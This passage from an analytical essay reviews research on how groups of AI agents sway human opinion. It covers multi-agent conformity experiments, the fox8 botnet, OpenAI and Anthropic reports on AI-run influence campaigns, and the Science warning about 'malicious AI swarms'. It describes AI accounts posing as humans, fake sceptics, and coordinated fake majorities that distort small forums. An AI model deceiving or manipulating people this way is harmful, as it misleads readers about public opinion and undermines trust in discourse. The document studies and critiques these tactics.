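| Values | All three opposed | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Values | One opposed | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Values | One opposed, later all three | 11 | −5 | 9 |

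Lee and Lee emphasise that opinions on factual questions changed most when all three agents opposed the participant. But this measure counts people who became surer of their original answer the same as people who moved towards the agents. The net move towards the opposing side was about the same with three opponents as with one. Of the 41 people who faced three opponents on a factual question, 10 moved only towards them, 7 moved only away, and the other 24 did neither.

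Chance differences between the groups were also large. In the first round, the second and third groups both had one opponent and two supporters, yet the estimates imply that opinions on factual questions had already changed by 19 points in one group and 11 in the other. About 46% of those who faced three opponents switched sides at least once on the factual question, compared with 26% of those who faced one, but this difference could also be due to chance.

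Confidence on factual questions rose most when the opposition grew from one agent to three, and by the last round the increase was significantly larger than with a single opponent throughout. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. However, confidence rose in every group, and there was no group without agents, so some of the rise may come from considering the same question five times.

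On questions of values, the number of opposing agents had no detectable effect on how much participants changed their opinions. This suggests the agents' influence was mostly informational, since people who only wanted to avoid standing alone would probably have given way on tipping as well. Participants also reported changing their actual beliefs more than giving answers they didn't believe, though people may not notice or admit that they gave in to pressure. Disagreeing with three programs may also be less uncomfortable than disagreeing with three people. If so, covert AI accounts could exert more pressure than these agents did, because readers would take them for people.

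Some participants also thought the unanimous agreement looked scripted. Participants rated their trust in the three opponents at about 3.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the agents in the divided group. Two of the three agents in the divided group took the participant's side, which may help explain the higher rating, but some participants dismissed those two as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. One person who was supposed to face three opponents said that all the agents had agreed with them, so the agents may not always have argued as intended.

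Two other studies did find a stronger effect from larger groups. Lee and Lee report that *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that people felt more pressure and often changed their stance when several agents gave the same opinion. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), participants discussed two paintings with either one agent or five, and their opinions shifted significantly more with five. But five agents can also offer more reasons than one, and the number of claims was closely linked to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Lee and Lee's own study always used three agents and changed only how many disagreed, so it is the better test of whether agreement itself persuades.

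### Watching another AI change its mind

Agents can also influence people by taking their side and then changing their position. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had an AI encourage them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, the AI also tried to persuade a second AI called Yuu, which began by raising doubts. Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five turns in two of these groups and remained unconvinced in the other.

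Participants later rated how far they had accepted the advice at each turn, and their ratings jumped at the point where Yuu gave way. Among those who had made small talk with Yuu beforehand, attitudes improved 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu gave way than when it didn't.

However, attitudes did not change significantly more with a persuaded Yuu than with no second AI. The published differences imply that a persuaded Yuu added 0.27 points to the change after small talk and subtracted 0.16 when there was no small talk. An unconvinced Yuu significantly reduced the change, by 0.36 points compared with having no second AI. As in Asch's experiments, having one ally may have made it easier for participants to resist. If bystanders in a thread react similarly, a visible sceptic could reduce persuasion more than a visible convert increases it. A dishonest operator could fake either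 one, and a fake sceptic could make people doubt good advice.

The attitude scores also measure persuasion less directly than their name suggests. Before the chat, participants said how they usually ate, and afterwards they said how they would like to eat. People may want to eat better even when nobody has persuaded them. The comparison between groups accounts for this, but it doesn't show that anyone's diet changed.

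### Groups with more agents than people

Agents can also become the majority in a group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with a game for 24 players, some people and some AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random without telling them who their partner was. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the descriptions were. The players had no set vocabulary, so any shared description had to spread from pair to pair.

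The table shows the average semantic similarity of the descriptions in the last round, where a higher number means more agreement.

| People | AI agents | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents helped people agree, but that agents disrupted agreement when they made up a third or half of the group, because people and agents didn't fully adapt to each other. With 18 agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' wording. The agents started with similar descriptions because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more from their partners than the agents did.

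The two groups that agreed most settled on different descriptions of the shape. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. An LLM scored from 0 to 1 how much the descriptions compared the shape to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, although they had helped to produce it.

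It took fewer agents to influence a group's wording than its ideas. Chen and colleagues scored the agents' contribution to the lasting vocabulary, adjusting for the number of agents so that 50% would mean an agent contributed as much as a person. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7%, which means each agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as each person. The equivalent score for the ideas behind the words was only about 36%, but it was 100% with 18 agents.

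After the game, participants looked back at nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. In the groups with 3 to 12 agents, participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought the partner was an AI. With 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that conformity outweighed the reluctance because the agents' wording in these groups was close to the group norm.

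That last result comes from only six people. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, since some people may have guessed that an AI wrote a description because they disliked it.

The pattern across the five groups is uncertain too, because each share of agents seems to have been tested in only one group. The comparison with 12.5% agents, for example, covers only three agents. When Chen and colleagues repeated the game with eight agents running on a weaker model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. They attribute the rise to the model, but ordinary differences between groups could also explain it.

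The game also rewards people for matching their partners, so it makes sense for them to use the most common wording whether or not they like it. In an argument about a street closure, people gain little by repeating the majority's view if they think it is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how AI could change a community's language than of how it could change political opinions.

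### AI-run accounts on real platforms

An early network of AI-run accounts operated on Twitter in 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals, because operators sometimes posted these refusals by accident. Most of the accounts they checked belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some linked to the same three suspicious websites. Those links led Yang and Menczer to 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet after one of the sites.

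The accounts in the fox8 botnet mostly promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen photos to look like real people. They had 74 followers on average, about 14 of them from inside the network. They were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as accounts in a comparison group were. This activity could make a post look popular without any outside interest. It also helped to expose the accounts, since detectors that looked only at their text couldn't reliably tell them from people. The original search could find only operators who had made a particular mistake, so fox8 may have been cruder than networks that nobody found.

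AI companies now report on campaigns that used their models, sometimes with engagement figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. The operators posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook to flood the comment sections. OpenAI found no comment with ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. According to OpenAI, a Russia-linked campaign on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn also appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

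OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale. The Decoder reports that none of the campaigns in an early OpenAI report went above the second level. OpenAI later gave the lowest rating, Category One, to a China-linked campaign about technology and tariffs, because it had stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another China-linked operation, in which fake accounts criticised American data centres and some posed as Americans or Chinese immigrants. According to PC Gamer, that campaign also received a Category One rating.

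OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the posting account seems to have mattered more than the use of AI.

At least one operation tried to imitate a discussion. In a campaign that OpenAI calls Sneer Review, one account typically posted a comment and several others replied, apparently to make the interest look genuine. Anthropic describes a commercial service with over 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. The service used Claude to help decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Its accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but that figure doesn't measure whether anyone responded.

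### What low engagement can and can't show

These reports are good evidence that writing thousands of comments with AI doesn't guarantee an audience. But each company mainly sees campaigns that use its own models, and operators can avoid both companies by running a model on their own computers. Investigators are also less likely to find the campaigns that hide best, so the exposed ones may be less skilful than average.

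Likes and replies also don't fully measure which side appears to be in the majority. Suppose that 12 people in Maya's thread support the street closure and 8 oppose it. If someone adds ten fake accounts that comment against it, opponents outnumber supporters 18 to 12. As long as people see those comments, they can make the closure look unpopular without getting any likes. In a thread with 1,200 supporters and 800 opponents, reversing the apparent majority would take more than 400 fake accounts. A small local forum is therefore easier to distort than a famous argument on X, but the forum campaign would look insignificant in a report that counted total views.

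The exposed campaigns may still have failed, because platforms often place comments with no likes far down the page, where few people read them. To find out whether an apparent majority influenced readers, researchers would need to know who saw the comments and what those readers then believed about public opinion and the issue itself.

### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, the journal Science published a warning by Schroeder and colleagues about "malicious AI swarms". They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal but vary what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

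Schroeder and colleagues mainly argue that people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm of AI agents could post similar views in communities that appear unconnected, so that each post seems to confirm the others independently. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass politicians or journalists into leaving public life, and flood the web with false claims that later LLMs would learn from. As people became unsure who was real, they might retreat into private groups or pay attention only to celebrities and large organisations.

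Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posting, and that people may respond by relying more on verified news outlets or smaller communities. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes Jonas Kunst, who co-led the work, as saying that coordinated AI lowers the cost of influence but that the team isn't predicting outcomes.

The main reason for doubt is the poor reach of exposed campaigns, including the Russian operation of 2016 that Schroeder and colleagues themselves discuss. CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, which announces an interview with Schroeder and Kunst, calls earlier operations an unreliable baseline for current risk. This is a fair point about 2016, when people had to write most of the posts, but it is less convincing for the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, whose operators already had LLMs and still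 mostly failed to attract attention.

But none of those campaigns clearly had every feature of a swarm. Most look more like people using AI to write comments than like thousands of agents running themselves. The service that Anthropic describes comes closest, with lasting personas, coordinated accounts, decisions about individual posts and a presence on two platforms. More independent agents could keep accounts active long enough to build the following that most campaigns seem to have lacked. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 karma points within a few months, so AI-written comments can earn an account a good reputation in the right community. But people checked every comment from those accounts, and the task was to write one good argument at a time.

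The experiments with several agents only partly support the warning. Lee and Lee's participants grew more confident as more agents opposed them, but three opponents had no greater net effect than one. The participants also knew they were talking to AI and had to read every message. Looking human would help a covert swarm, but people could easily scroll past its messages, which would weaken its effect. No field experiment seems to show which matters more.

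Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms find swarms by looking for unusual coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. That approach would have worked on fox8, but agents could learn to vary their behaviour. Genuine protests can also produce a sudden burst of similar posts. If a detector or a suspicious user mistakes Maya's neighbours for bots, their objections to the street closure may count for less. People on 4chan kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had taken his down.
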